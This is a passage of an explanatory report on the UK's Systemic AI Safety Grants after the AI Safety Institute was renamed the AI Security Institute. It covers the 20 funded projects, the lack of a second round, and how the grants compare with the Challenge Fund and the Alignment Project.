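# The UK's Systemic AI Safety Grants after the AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute

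## What the government promised in 2024 and what the renaming changed

The Systemic AI Safety Grants are a UK government programme that pays for research on how society can withstand the risks of widely used AI. In 2024 the government promised the programme up to £8.5 million, in phases. The first phase funded 20 projects, and no official notice of a second round has been found.

The programme belongs to the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. The government set it up in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it on 14 February 2025. It has more than 100 technical staff and is best known for examining new models before companies release them. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to compel companies to share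 their models, so this work depends on their goodwill. The grants are a small part of AISI's funding, to which the government announced an additional £120 million in October 2026 (Hürriyet Daily News, *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*). AISI was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) until July 2026, when the prime minister broke up the department and moved AISI to the Cabinet Office (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026).

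### What "systemic" means

AISI began by testing new AI models to see, for example, whether they could help someone carry out a cyberattack. In an October 2024 post for the opening of the grants, it defined systemic AI safety as the effort to understand and reduce the broader risks of deploying AI in society, beyond the capabilities of individual models. Researchers in this field might study how exposed a hospital or a power grid is to an AI-assisted attack, and how to reduce that exposure, perhaps by using AI in its defence.

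The danger a model poses depends on its target's defences as well as its hacking skills. A model with modest skills is still a danger to a hospital that runs old, unpatched software, while a well-defended power grid may withstand a much more skilled model.

AISI's *Examples of systemic AI safety projects* (2024) made the same distinction for applicants, using misinformation as the example. Finding ways for people to trust legitimate digital content, even when AI output is often unreliable, was in scope, but retraining a model to make fewer factual errors was not. AISI set a horizon of two to five years and was less interested in highly advanced capabilities that might take much longer to arrive.

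Within those limits, AISI suggested a very wide range of work, including how insurers might price AI risks, identifiers and activity logs for AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision), and what happens when a service that everyone depends on suddenly goes down. It listed ten sectors, from schools and courts to food and water. In its worked example, public bodies did not know how heavily people relied on chatbots for legal and medical advice, had no standard measure of how much reliance was appropriate, and had no scenarios for what might happen in either profession if the advice went wrong at scale.

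Some of AISI's example topics already concerned security, including automated defences against cyberattacks and tools for screening orders of synthetic genetic material, which someone could use to make a pathogen. A few others involved bias, such as whether AI in emergency response would reinforce existing prejudices or AI in transport planning would skew access to services.

### The £8.5 million

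Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, announced the programme on 22 May 2024 at the AI Seoul Summit, which the UK co-hosted with South Korea. The UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding* put the funding at "up to" £8.5 million. Donelan presented the grants as an expansion of the institute's work. With tests for AI models in place, she said, the next task was "making AI safe across the whole of society". The government made no firm commitment to fund projects beyond the first awards, saying that the most promising proposals would grow into longer-term projects and "could receive further funding".

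The AI Safety Institute's *Systemic AI safety fast grants* (2024) gave researchers a little more detail that day. AISI expected to offer around 20 exploratory or proof-of-concept grants, and said it would then invite bids for more substantial proposals. The idea was to spend small sums quickly, find out which problems deserved more money, and then fund those with larger grants.

Also on 22 May, Rishi Sunak called a general election. Labour won it on 4 July, and Peter Kyle became technology secretary. The new government kept the grants programme, and Kyle opened it to applicants on 15 October 2024. A day later, in a written parliamentary answer titled *Artificial Intelligence*, the minister Clark (2024) cited the programme as an example of how the government was reducing barriers to research.

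When the grants launched in October, the UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely* set out a first phase worth £4 million, which would back around 20 projects with up to £200,000 each. The full fund was still worth £8.5 million. The remaining £4.5 million, about 53% of the total, would become available "in due course as further phases are launched".

AISI was most definite about the second-phase grants in its answers to frequently asked questions, titled *Systemic AI Safety Grants*. It wrote that the programme "will have two phases" and that AISI would judge the first phase partly by whether that phase identified promising directions for larger grants in the second. It did not explain how to get second-phase funding, saying only that more information would follow later. The University of Cambridge reposted a version of the call under the same title,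 in which AISI describes the first awards as "seed grants" and says it "plan[s]" to offer "more substantial awards" in future rounds.

Side by side, the two parts of the promise looked like this at the end of 2024:

| | First phase | Later phases |
|---|---|---|
| Money | £4 million | £4.5 million, by subtraction |
| Number of grants | About 20 | Not given |
| Size of each grant | Up to £200,000 | "More substantial" |
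| Length | 12 months | Not given |
| Applications | 15 October to 26 November 2024 | No date |
| Planned start | 5 February 2025 | No date |

The government planned later phases of the grants but made a firm commitment only to the first, for which researchers could read the terms, apply by a deadline and expect a decision. Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details* described the full £8.5 million as "earmarked", which is a fair reading of the launch announcement, but the government never set a date for spending the rest or any condition that would oblige it to.

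The plan for further phases was serious, though, and AISI had built the first phase around it. One of its three goals for phase one was to identify promising ways of reducing risk that it could promote in future phases. Phase one was also meant to find directions for larger grants. Both aims lose much of their point if no further phase comes, and AISI would have had little reason to set them if it had always meant to stop at 20 small projects.

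AISI also expected to use the results of the first phase to guide its choices in the second, so a second round was some way off. The official listing, the AI Safety Institute's *Systemic Safety Grants*, had projects starting on 5 February 2025 and running for 12 months, and the grant conditions allowed extensions only in exceptional circumstances. On that timetable, the results would be in by early 2026. The schedule could therefore explain a lack of news about a second round during 2025, whatever AISI's priorities were, but it is less likely to explain a lack of news late in 2026.

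According to the same listing, AISI planned to make its final decisions on the first awards by mid-January 2025. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and Innovate UK, both part of the public research funder UK Research and Innovation, ran the assessment, but AISI chose which projects to fund. If it kept to that timetable, it chose them about a month before it changed its name, so the list of winners would be poor evidence of what the renamed institute wanted to fund.

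### The new name

Kyle announced the renaming at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, nine days after the grants were due to start. The official account consists of three documents. That day, the UK government published a press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. On 24 February, Kyle followed it with a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons committee on science and technology (Kyle, 2025), and a written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025).

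The three overlap heavily. In each, the government named the same serious risks "with security implications": the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, and enable crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. In all three it also announced a new criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home office, the interior ministry, and study, among other subjects, the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse. AISI would also work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre. Kyle told Onwurah that AISI now had instructions to take a leading role in testing models, open or closed, wherever they came from.

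According to the press release, AISI would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle wrote in the letter that DSIT was dealing with those subjects through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports work on bias and discrimination, and through its work on AI assurance, meaning the checks that show whether an AI system is fit to use. Neither is obviously about freedom of speech, so it is unclear who, if anyone, took on that subject.

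Officially, almost none of this was new. Kyle said at the launch that the institute's work "won't change", and told Parliament that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on". Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, also said the institute's focus had been on security from the start.

Kyle's description of the institute's priorities is reasonable for the model testing, which would be expected to look for weapons and cyberattack risks, but it fits the grants badly. In May 2024 the UK government said the programme was designed to "broaden the Institute's remit" to include systemic AI safety. In October the institute called systemic safety a key area of focus, and the government described the evaluation of models as "just one part of its mission". The institute took on systemic safety during its first year, so that work cannot be among the priorities it had "always" had.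 Kyle was either leaving the systemic work out of his description or not thinking about it.

The second possibility deserves some weight, because none of the three February documents mentions the grants, the £8.5 million or the term "systemic AI safety", even though the first projects in AISI's programme on the subject were due to begin that month.

But the government did not rule out systemic risk either, as it was not one of the two subjects excluded by name. Kyle came close to it at the end of the letter. Citing the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, Kyle warned that harm might come from AI models themselves as well as from people who misuse them, and that the government could not ignore this as it deployed AI across the economy, society and "the critical infrastructure that keeps our nation secure". Kyle's statement to Parliament has nearly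 the same passage and adds that AISI would be "critical to this mission". Critical infrastructure is central to the systemic programme, but the passage is about models that act without human direction, and it mentions infrastructure as one of the places where they might do damage. It shows that the subject remained within AISI's interests, but is weak evidence that anyone intended to pay for a second round of grants.

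A better test is to compare the February list with the topics on which AISI had invited proposals four months earlier. The cyber and biosecurity topics fit the new focus. The questions about bias in emergency services and transport fall under the explicit exclusion, but they were a small part of the call. Most of the other topics (jobs, schools, courts, insurance and excessive reliance on chatbots) were neither excluded nor listed among the serious risks.

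Misinformation is the least clear case. The government put deepfakes and misinformation at the top of its October 2024 announcement, alongside cyberattacks, but in February 2025 it mentioned cyberattacks and not misinformation. Kyle did speak of protecting citizens from people who would use AI against "our institutions, democratic values, and way of life", a phrase broad enough that it could cover a foreign disinformation campaign. But research on what people should believe online is close to the subject of freedom of speech, which AISI was now to avoid.

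The letter also hints that the government saw safe adoption as work for others outside AISI. Kyle described AI assurance, which was part of DSIT's wider work rather than AISI's, as what "ensures we're adopting AI safely and responsibly across the economy". When he opened the systemic grants in October, he had given them much the same purpose, which was to make AI systems safe and trustworthy as the country rolled them out across the economy. The similarity may only reflect a minister's stock phrase. Kyle did not say that systemic safety was moving out of AISI, which later announced the awards under its new name in *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced*.

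In July 2026 the government broke up DSIT, the department to which Kyle had assigned bias and free speech. The Cabinet Office took over AISI, and an enlarged Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport took over responsibility for tackling misinformation and disinformation. Cyberattacks and deepfakes, which the 2024 grants had put under one heading, now fall largely to different ministers.

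## The 20 funded projects and the search for a second round

More than half of the 20 projects AISI funded have little to do with the security threats the government named in February 2025. AISI announced the awards under its new name in April 2025. It has very probably not held a second open competition since, though there is no public sign that it decided against one.

### How AISI chose the projects

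AISI received more than 300 applications from universities, businesses and non-profit organisations in the UK and abroad, and funded fewer than 7% of them. According to AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience*, the post that announced the awards, the selection had three steps:

1. More than 150 external reviewers cut the field to 82 applications.
2. A panel of experts assessed those 82 on merit and potential impact. Siân John, chief technology officer of the cybersecurity company NCC Group, chaired the panel.
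3. AISI made the final selection.

The AI Safety Institute had warned applicants that the first step, shortlisting, might be partly random, and in April it did not say whether it had been. It had also told them that it would base the last step on the panel's recommendations and the programme's objectives, which it wrote before its name changed.

According to AISI's list of posts, the announcement appeared on 3 April 2025, seven weeks after the renaming. AISI may have chosen the projects before the renaming, since the AI Safety Institute's original timetable put the decision in mid-January at the latest.

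The programme ran late at some point. In April, AISI expected findings from the projects "over the next 12 months", which suggests they started around then rather than on 5 February as planned. Perhaps only the paperwork was delayed. If AISI made the funding decision a month or more late, it could have done so with the new focus in mind.

The new name on the announcement is therefore very weak evidence of how AISI chose the projects. Comparing the panel's recommendations with AISI's final list would show whether AISI passed over highly rated projects that had nothing to do with security, but outsiders cannot do this because the announcement lists only the winners. They can see that AISI, under its new name, went ahead with a broad set of projects and publicised them, including one to train trade union members in the risks of AI.

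### What the projects are about

The table below sorts the 20 projects by how close they are to the security focus of February 2025. A project counts as close if its title, or a description from AISI or the project's leaders, concerns deliberate misuse of AI or protecting AI systems and data from intruders. It counts as far if it concerns harm that could arise from ordinary use, without an attacker. The doubtful projects could fit either group.

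| Organisations | Subject | Security focus |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford | Safety of AI agents that operate a computer | Close |
| Alan Turing Institute | AI-enabled disinformation and public disorder | Close |
| Imperial College London | Running AI models confidentially | Close |
| Edinburgh | AI agents in competitive and cooperative games | Doubtful |
| King's College London | Cooperation among AI agents | Doubtful |
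| Leeds | AI agents in telecoms | Doubtful |
| Oxford, McGill and Mila | AI agents that check information | Doubtful |
| Southampton, University College London and Queensland University of Technology | AI that works out where a photo was taken | Doubtful |
| East Anglia and Sussex | Resilience and accountability in "AI navigation" | Doubtful |
| Queen Mary | Workplace skills for countering systemic risks | Far |
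| Ulster | AI agents in judicial decisions | Far |
| Glasgow and Edinburgh | AI in smart wearables | Far |
| Cambridge and Anglia Ruskin | AI in the public sector | Far |
| King's College London, Seabot Maritime and Frontier Robotics | Training people to work with AI-driven machines | Far |
| Nottingham | Investigating AI safety incidents | Far |
| Newton's Tree | Oversight of language models in clinical care | Far |
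| Health and Safety Executive and Emlyn Square | AI in high-hazard workplaces | Far |
| Edinburgh | AI guidance on investment | Far |
| Coventry | Synthetic data for self-driving vehicles | Far |
| Oxford | AI support for hard choices | Far |

By this rule, three of the 20 projects are close, six are doubtful and 11 are far. The far group would still be the majority even if every doubtful project counted as close.

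Three of the doubtful projects study how AI agents behave towards one another. In the games research, AISI was interested in whether agents might start to compete or collude without anyone designing them to. No attacker is involved, but Kyle's February letter warned of harm from AI models themselves, so a generous reader could count these projects as security work.

The photo project is also doubtful, because its title presents the subject as privacy but a stalker could use the same technology to find someone. A tool for checking information is useful against falsehoods from both hostile campaigns and honest mistakes. The East Anglia project's title is too vague to show where the project belongs.

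Of the 11 projects classed as far, Glasgow's has the most debatable classification, because its title refers to "societal vulnerabilities". But AISI listed it under privacy, and the title does not mention attackers.

None of the 20 project titles mentions bias, which the government had said AISI would not focus on. This is weak evidence that AISI screened the subject out, since bias was only a small part of the original call.

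The Turing Institute's project fits the new security focus best. Alexander Babuta, Ardi Janjeva and Sam Stockwell set out to study how people could use synthetic content to inflame unrest during a crisis, such as in the hours after an attack, when little is known. Because this misinformation research also concerns public order, it is easy to defend as security work.

Adel Bibi's project at Oxford is on AI agents that can send emails, make bank transactions and book travel. An attacker who tricks such an agent could do anything the owner has allowed the agent to do. Bibi said in the Oxford Robotics Institute's *Oxford researchers help shape new UK strategy for AI resilience* that the team would develop new ways to evaluate these systems, look for where an attacker could get in, and work towards certifying and defending them.

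Nick Hawes and Ruth Chang, also at Oxford, worked on a problem that doesn't involve an attacker. People now ask AI systems for help with life-changing decisions, and Hawes said that the systems were not built to engage with what makes such decisions difficult. The project's name, "The Parity Model", refers to Chang's philosophical idea that two options can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they are not equally good, as may be true of two very different careers. A system that only scores the options and recommends the highest-scoring one would miss this. The researchers wanted to build a system that recognises a hard choice and helps the person work through it.

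Carl Macrae at Nottingham proposed ways to investigate AI safety incidents and learn from them, roughly as aviation accident investigators do. His proposal is close to the original idea of systemic safety, because the lessons might concern a hospital's procedures or a regulator's rules as much as the AI model.

These are aims, and there is much less public evidence of results. The AI Safety Institute required grant holders to make every reasonable effort to share what they learned with the public, to release any software under an open-source licence, and to present work in progress at regular meetings. Individual projects may well have released papers and software through their universities. But AISI's list of posts, which runs to 26 October 2026, has no entry on the findings of the 20 projects as a group or on an evaluation of the programme.

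The lack of a public evaluation matters for the second round because people outside AISI cannot tell whether the first phase found the directions for larger grants that AISI had hoped it would, or whether AISI ever assessed this.

### The official record on a second round

AISI's *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety* opened the programme as "Phase 1", but when AISI announced the winners six months later, it did not mention phases or say what might follow. That announcement would have been a natural place to mention a second round if one was in preparation.

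Similarly, AISI wrote on its grants page in the spring of 2025 that the application window was closed, that the 20 projects were in their "delivery period", and that this was the first grant scheme it had delivered. It gave no date for another window. A copy of the page stored in May 2026 still has this text, but the text is about a year older and doesn't show the position at that time. It includes an invitation for researchers to attend a Challenge Fund webinar on 11 March 2025.

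By April 2026 AISI had updated the page to list the systemic grants among its past programmes, mark them as closed and describe "the first 20 projects" as underway. The word "first" leaves room for more projects, but AISI would have had little reason to list the programme as past if it expected to reopen it soon.

AISI was still describing the grants in phases in the summer of 2025. In *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), it answered a question about unsuccessful applicants to "the Systemic Safety Phase 1 programme" and to the Challenge Fund, a £5 million fund opened that March. AISI encouraged both groups to try the Alignment Project, its new fund for research on making AI systems act as intended. The answer probably dates from 30 July, because the only change AISI recorded in the August version was a set of questions from a webinar.

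The question was about the Alignment Project, so AISI did not have to mention other funds. But if a second systemic round had been a few months away, it would have been the obvious place to send a rejected systemic applicant.

The government has not publicly withdrawn its original promise. The AI Safety Institute's May 2024 guidance, which included a plan for later bids, was still online in January 2026. The page showed no updates since publication, so it is more likely that officials forgot about it than that they still intended to follow the plan.

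The most recent statement about future grants is more encouraging but less specific. AISI wrote on the website of *The Alignment Project*, in a notice still online in August 2026, that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026 but expected to run "further academic grant programs". These may or may not include a second systemic round.

AISI kept working on the subject in the meantime. Its posts describe its approach to building societal resilience (mid-2025), a pilot study on how much AI raises workers' productivity (February 2026), and a partnership with Microsoft that covers research on societal resilience (May 2026). The lack of a second round is poor evidence that AISI lost interest in how AI affects society. It may have preferred to do more of the work itself or with partners.

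### The claim that DSIT confirmed a second phase

One source reports a second round. BABL AI, a consultancy that audits AI systems, published *UK Government Launches £8.5 Million Grants Program to Boost AI Safety Research* (Werner, 2024) in October 2024 and updated it in September 2025. According to the update, DSIT confirmed a second phase in July 2025, worth £4–4.5 million, with a call for proposals expected in October and decisions by early 2026.

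Werner names no source for this, and no official announcement that matches it has come to light. Other parts of the update also fit badly with AISI's own account:

- Werner has AISI making the awards in February 2025. AISI announced them in April.
- Werner writes that researchers from the US and Canada jointly led some projects. AISI's list of winners includes Canadian and Australian institutions, but no US university.
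- Werner describes work on deepfakes in elections and on the energy sector. None of the 20 titles mentions either.
- Werner cites a summer 2025 report called "State of AI Systemic Risks" and attributes it to the AI Safety Institute, a name the institute had dropped months earlier. No report of that title is on AISI's list of posts.

The details of the supposed second phase could also have been worked out without inside knowledge. The £4.5 million is what the first phase left over, and a call in October with decisions early the next year is the first round's timetable shifted 12 months later.

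The claim is probably wrong. An official may have described a real plan that later fell through, but Werner's update is not good enough evidence that one existed.

### What the silence can show

AISI's silence about a second round is evidence that none opened only if AISI would normally have advertised one. It advertised the first round widely, with a blog post, an entry in the government's list of grants and a ministerial announcement. It also advertised the Challenge Fund, with an official notice on Contracts Finder, the government's public list of contract opportunities, on 5 March 2025 (DSIT, 2025) and a second notice on 3 July (DSIT, 2025). A fund has to reach researchers to get good applications, so it would be very odd for AISI to open a £4.5 million competition without any public record that researchers could find.

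The list of blog posts is incomplete, however, which weakens it as evidence. It omits the openings of the Challenge Fund and the Alignment Project, as well as a post from about June 2025 in which AISI announced changes to the Challenge Fund. It could also omit a call for a second systemic round. The list and the grants page, where AISI presented the programme as a past one by April 2026, are together stronger evidence that there was no second competition.

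None of this shows that AISI cancelled the second phase. It may have postponed the decision, put the money into another fund or never formally decided. Researchers waiting for a call would have seen the same thing in each case.

The lack of a call also doesn't rule out smaller payments. AISI could have extended some of the 20 grants, or given the most promising teams more money without a competition. UKRI's award records and DSIT's spending data are better places to look for such payments than AISI's blog. A minister's answer to a parliamentary question could settle whether the second phase is still planned.

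### The remaining £4.5 million

There is no public account of what happened to the rest of the £8.5 million. Twenty grants at the maximum of £200,000 would have used the whole £4 million set aside for the first phase, leaving £4.5 million. The unspent part would be larger if some teams asked for less, but AISI did not give the size of each award when it announced the winners.

It is also possible that nobody ever set the £4.5 million aside, since the government had promised only "up to" £8.5 million.

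In its annual report, DSIT (2026) put continued investment in AISI at £240 million, within a research budget that runs from 2026–27 to 2029–30. A second phase of £4.5 million would take up less than 2% of that investment, so AISI could still afford one. However, the £240 million is a total for the whole institute and does not show whether AISI plans to fund a second phase.

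## How the Challenge Fund and the Alignment Project compare

After it changed its name, AISI opened two more grant programmes in 2025, the Challenge Fund in March and the Alignment Project in July. Neither was a second round of the systemic grants. The Challenge Fund split £5 million among four areas, one of which covered part of the same subject as the systemic grants. No list of its awards appears to be public. The Alignment Project is much larger, but it funds research on a different problem, and AISI is one of its 16 funders.

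| | Systemic grants | Challenge Fund | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Helping society withstand the risks of widely used AI | Research on four AI security problems, including societal resilience | Making AI systems act as intended and keeping them under control |
| Money | £4 million for the first phase, out of up to £8.5 million | £5 million | £15 million at launch, over £27 million by February 2026 |
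| Grant size | Up to £200,000 | £50,000 to £200,000 | £50,000 to £1 million, with room for more |
| Who could apply | UK-based organisations, with partners abroad | Universities and non-profits in any country | Universities, non-profits and businesses in any country |
| Who assessed | External reviewers and an expert panel, then AISI | AISI | AISI researchers, then an independent panel and a selection board; each funder could also score |
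| Applications | More than 300 | More than 100 in the first three months | More than 800 |
| Awards | 20 | No public list | 60 |
| Status in late 2026 | Closed, no sign of a second round | Closed since 1 August 2025 | Closed, similar programme unlikely in 2026 |

### The Challenge Fund

The government opened the Challenge Fund on 5 March 2025, less than three weeks after the renaming. In its press release, *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*, it linked the fund to the institute's "renewed security focus". That phrase is slightly at odds with Kyle's assurance in February that the institute's work would not change.

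The Challenge Fund's £5 million could pay for 25 projects at the maximum of £200,000 or 100 at the minimum of £50,000. Researchers at universities and non-profits anywhere in the world could apply. The systemic grants had been for UK-based organisations working with partners abroad, according to AISI's *Systemic AI Safety Grants FAQ* (2024). However, the Challenge Fund excluded businesses, some of which had won systemic grants.

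Business Wales' *Challenge Fund* names the four priority areas, and UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute launches challenge fund* explains them briefly:

- **Safeguards:** preventing people from misusing AI.
- **Control:** designing and testing ways to keep AI systems in check, so that people can monitor them and step in.
- **Alignment:** making an AI system's goals and actions match what people intend.
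- **Societal resilience:** helping systems and infrastructure withstand harm from AI.

Applicants began with a short expression of interest. Those shortlisted then spent four to six weeks refining a full proposal with a "research sponsor" from AISI. AISI allowed 12 weeks for shortlisting and another 12 for the final decision, so the process could take up to 30 weeks. The government had said at the launch that it would announce the successful projects within 12 weeks.

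Through the sponsors, AISI was more closely involved in the proposals than it had been in the systemic grants, where two UKRI bodies ran the assessment. The need for a sponsor may also have favoured subjects that AISI staff already worked on. A proposal about AI in the courts, for example, would need a sponsor who knew something about courts.

At first, AISI planned to pay most grants only at the end of the project, after approving a final report. Until then, a small charity might have had to cover up to £200,000 from its own funds. About three months after the launch, following feedback from applicants, AISI switched to monthly payments for work already done.

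### Societal resilience and the systemic call

The Challenge Fund's societal resilience area is the part of AISI's later grants most similar to the systemic programme, and AISI described the two in similar terms. It told Challenge Fund applicants that failures or misuse of AI in financial markets, healthcare and energy grids could cause "systemic disruptions". On the same page, it used the same three examples to describe the systemic grants, which it said aimed to increase "societal resilience to AI-related risks".

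Under the institute's new security focus, researchers could still propose systemic safety work on accidents that involve no attacker, because the Challenge Fund covered failures as well as misuse.

But the systemic call was wider, because AISI had asked for "sociotechnical" research, which studies a technology together with the people and institutions that use it. This covered effects on jobs, schools and courts that might appear even when the technology works as designed. For the Challenge Fund, the government asked for "clear, tangible security solutions" and emphasised protecting critical infrastructure.

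Some of the 20 systemic projects could probably have met those terms. Newton's Tree, which works on the oversight of language models in clinical care, could have presented its project as protecting healthcare from failures. Hawes and Chang would have had more trouble presenting their work on hard choices as a security solution. AISI welcomed Challenge Fund proposals outside the four areas, but only if they concerned the safe and secure development of AI, while much of the systemic programme was about its use.

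The fund also had less money for this work. An equal split would have given societal resilience £1.25 million, under a third of what the government set aside for the first systemic phase. AISI never promised an equal split, so the actual amount could have been much higher or lower.

Around June 2025, AISI revised its description of the priority areas to bring them closer to its own research agenda. It did not say in the announcement what had changed, so it is unclear whether societal resilience became more or less prominent.

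### An early close and no list of winners

AISI closed the Challenge Fund eight months earlier than planned. This is no longer obvious from the official March notice on Contracts Finder (2025), which now gives a closing date of 1 August 2025 but was last edited on 27 October.

Older copies of the notice survive on commercial websites that track public contracts. TenderBase's *AISI Challenge Fund Grant* (2025), copied ten days after the launch, lists a deadline of 31 March 2026. TenderBase attached the wrong buyer to the notice, with an address in Liverpool, so its copy alone would be weak evidence. But two other copies also fit a deadline at the end of March 2026. Stotles' *AISI Challenge Fund Grant*, copied two days after publication, lists the fund as closing "in a year", and Intelapp's *AISI Challenge Fund Grant*, copied in August 2025, puts the deadline seven months away.

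The 1 August deadline appears in a second official notice, Contracts Finder's *AISI Challenge Fund Grant* (2025). DSIT published it on 3 July, so AISI had chosen the earlier date by then, and researchers had about four weeks from publication to apply.

AISI has not publicly explained the change. It may have already had enough good proposals. It had received more than 100 by June, and the fund could support at most 100 projects even if every team asked for the minimum.

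AISI may also have wanted to make way for the Alignment Project, which opened on 30 July, two days before the Challenge Fund closed. The new programme covered control and alignment, two of the Challenge Fund's four areas. It did not cover societal resilience, and AISI does not seem to have opened another call for research on that subject since.

The lack of a public list of Challenge Fund awards is harder to explain by timing. Under AISI's timetable, even a team that applied on the last day should have had an answer by the end of February 2026. Individual winners may have announced their grants, but without a full list the public can't work out what share went to societal resilience.

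The Contracts Finder notices do not help, because their status, "closed", can mean either that the buyer is still considering applicants or that it received no suitable offers. Some of their other details look careless. The March notice gives 1 April 2026 as both the start and end date of the contract, and marks the opportunity as unsuitable for voluntary and community organisations, even though AISI had invited non-profits to apply.

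The Challenge Fund's terms are therefore good evidence that AISI still wanted proposals on societal resilience in March 2025, but they do not show that it funded any.

No source has been found that links the Challenge Fund's £5 million to the £4.5 million that remained from the systemic programme, so the similar amounts don't establish that AISI moved the money across. The government called the Challenge Fund "fresh funding", although it may only have meant that the money was new to applicants.

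The Challenge Fund was also a poor match for the larger follow-up grants that AISI had promised in 2024, because it kept the same £200,000 limit and invited new ideas. AISI could still have paid for the fund with the leftover money, but only budget records could show whether it did.

### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project offered larger grants, but for a different kind of research. AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* sets out two main questions: how people can prevent AI systems from taking dangerous actions even when the systems attempt them, and how developers can design systems that do not attempt them. Both are mainly about how AI systems behave, while the systemic grants were about the society around those systems.

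AISI launched the Alignment Project with £15 million and offered between £50,000 and £1 million for each piece of research. Tech.eu's *UK's AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025) also lists investment for start-ups and £5 million in credits for Amazon's cloud computing service. Businesses could apply, but the funders might buy a stake in the company instead of giving it a grant.

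AISI accepted non-technical research, including policy studies, if it fitted the Alignment Project's priorities. One winning project has something in common with systemic safety. Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues are applying the economics of incentives and information to AI, partly to design institutions and rules for systems already in use. Other projects have much less in common with it. For example, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are looking for ways to make the training of AI models more predictable.

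AISI's advice that unsuccessful systemic applicants try the Alignment Project was therefore useful only to some. A team studying cooperation among AI agents might have had a good chance, but one studying the use of AI in judicial decisions would probably have had to propose something quite different.

AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The winners came from eight countries, according to the government's February 2026 press release, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

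About 7% of applicants to each programme won a grant, but the two programmes turned people away at different stages:

- In the systemic competition, about 27% of applicants reached the shortlist, and about 24% of those won a grant.
- In the Alignment Project, about 13% reached the shortlist, and about 59% of those won.

AISI's own researchers had more influence over the Alignment Project than over the systemic competition. According to AISI's answers to applicants, its research sponsors judged the quality of the initial applications, the stage at which most applicants dropped out. An independent panel, from which AISI excluded the sponsors, assessed the full proposals. In the systemic competition, external reviewers did the initial screening.

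The high success rate among shortlisted alignment teams may also reflect their sponsors' help and the growth of the fund, which had increased by £12 million since its launch by the time AISI announced the awards.

Sixty awards from £27 million average £450,000 each, more than twice the maximum systemic grant. The £27 million may include the £5 million in cloud credits, in which case the average in cash would be about £370,000.

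### Who paid for it

The Alignment Project's £27 million is almost seven times the £4 million for the first phase of systemic grants. The £27 million is pooled money, so the ratio doesn't measure the government's relative priorities.

AISI lists 15 other backers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, several philanthropic and investment funds, and public bodies in Canada and Australia. Two more are UK public funders, UKRI and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds high-risk research. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total and almost half of the £12 million that AISI added after the launch.

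AISI does not give its own share in its announcements or its guidance to applicants. Subtracting OpenAI's contribution leaves about £21.4 million from AISI and the other 14 backers. AISI may have put in either more or less than it spent on the systemic grants.

In its guidance for applicants, AISI recommended that projects it funded directly last four to six months, compared with six to 24 months for the programme in general. Short projects tend to cost less, which is weak evidence that AISI's partners paid for many of the largest grants. But a short project can still be expensive, and AISI may simply have wanted to spend its money before the financial year ended in March.

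Partners may also find alignment easier to support than systemic safety. Mia Glaese, a research executive at OpenAI, said the company's support for the project "complements our internal alignment work". An AI company can use alignment research to improve its products, but it has less to gain from research on how courts or trade unions should respond to those products. The Alignment Project could therefore have grown much larger than the systemic programme even if AISI had given the two subjects equal weight.

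### The second round that did not open

When AISI announced the 60 awards in February 2026, it said applications for the next round would open that summer. In March, AISI's *Our priority research areas* still projected a summer opening. By August, AISI no longer expected to run that round in 2026, and no newer AISI call has come to light.

AISI did not give a reason. Lack of money may have been part of the reason. In February the government said the £27 million was now available, and by August AISI wrote that it had awarded more than that in the first round, so a second round may have needed new contributions.

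This makes the missing second round of systemic grants look less unusual. The government called the Alignment Project AISI's "flagship", and its subject fitted the institute's new focus, yet it did not get its second round on time either. AISI can evidently fail to repeat a grant programme without having lost interest in the subject. However, AISI told alignment researchers which season to expect the next round in and informed them when the plan changed, while systemic safety researchers got neither a date nor a public notice that the second phase would not go ahead.

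## Competing explanations of the shift in priorities

AISI has not said publicly why the systemic grants stopped after one round, so every explanation rests on indirect evidence. Kyle and AISI's chair said the institute's priorities had not changed, while critics said it was narrowing its work to security. AISI may also have moved many of the systemic questions into its own research, and this explanation fits the evidence best. That research is narrower than the grants were, though, and AISI seems to have published little of it since June 2026.

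### The claim that nothing changed

Kyle and AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, said that security had always been the institute's focus, but this is hard to reconcile with its 2023 remit. Rishi Sunak, who set up the institute, wanted it to explore every kind of AI risk, including "social harms like bias and misinformation", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

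Bias was also a long-standing concern of British AI policy. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) trace it to a 2016 House of Commons committee report in *From Turing to Tomorrow*. They find that in 2021 the government's thinking on AI regulation still focused more on bias, transparency and jobs than on national security.

Hogarth's claim is stronger if it is about how the institute spent its time. In May 2024 the AI Safety Institute wrote that it had so far focused on how models "could be misused or cause inadvertent harm", and its first published test results covered cyber, chemical and biological capabilities. Much of that is security work, but studying inadvertent harm is not. The institute was also describing its past focus to explain why it now wanted to look beyond models.

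The institute did not go ahead with the second phase of grants it had planned, and it did not tell researchers why. This also counts against the official view, since an institute with unchanged priorities would probably have run the second phase, or at least explained why it had not.

### What the critics objected to

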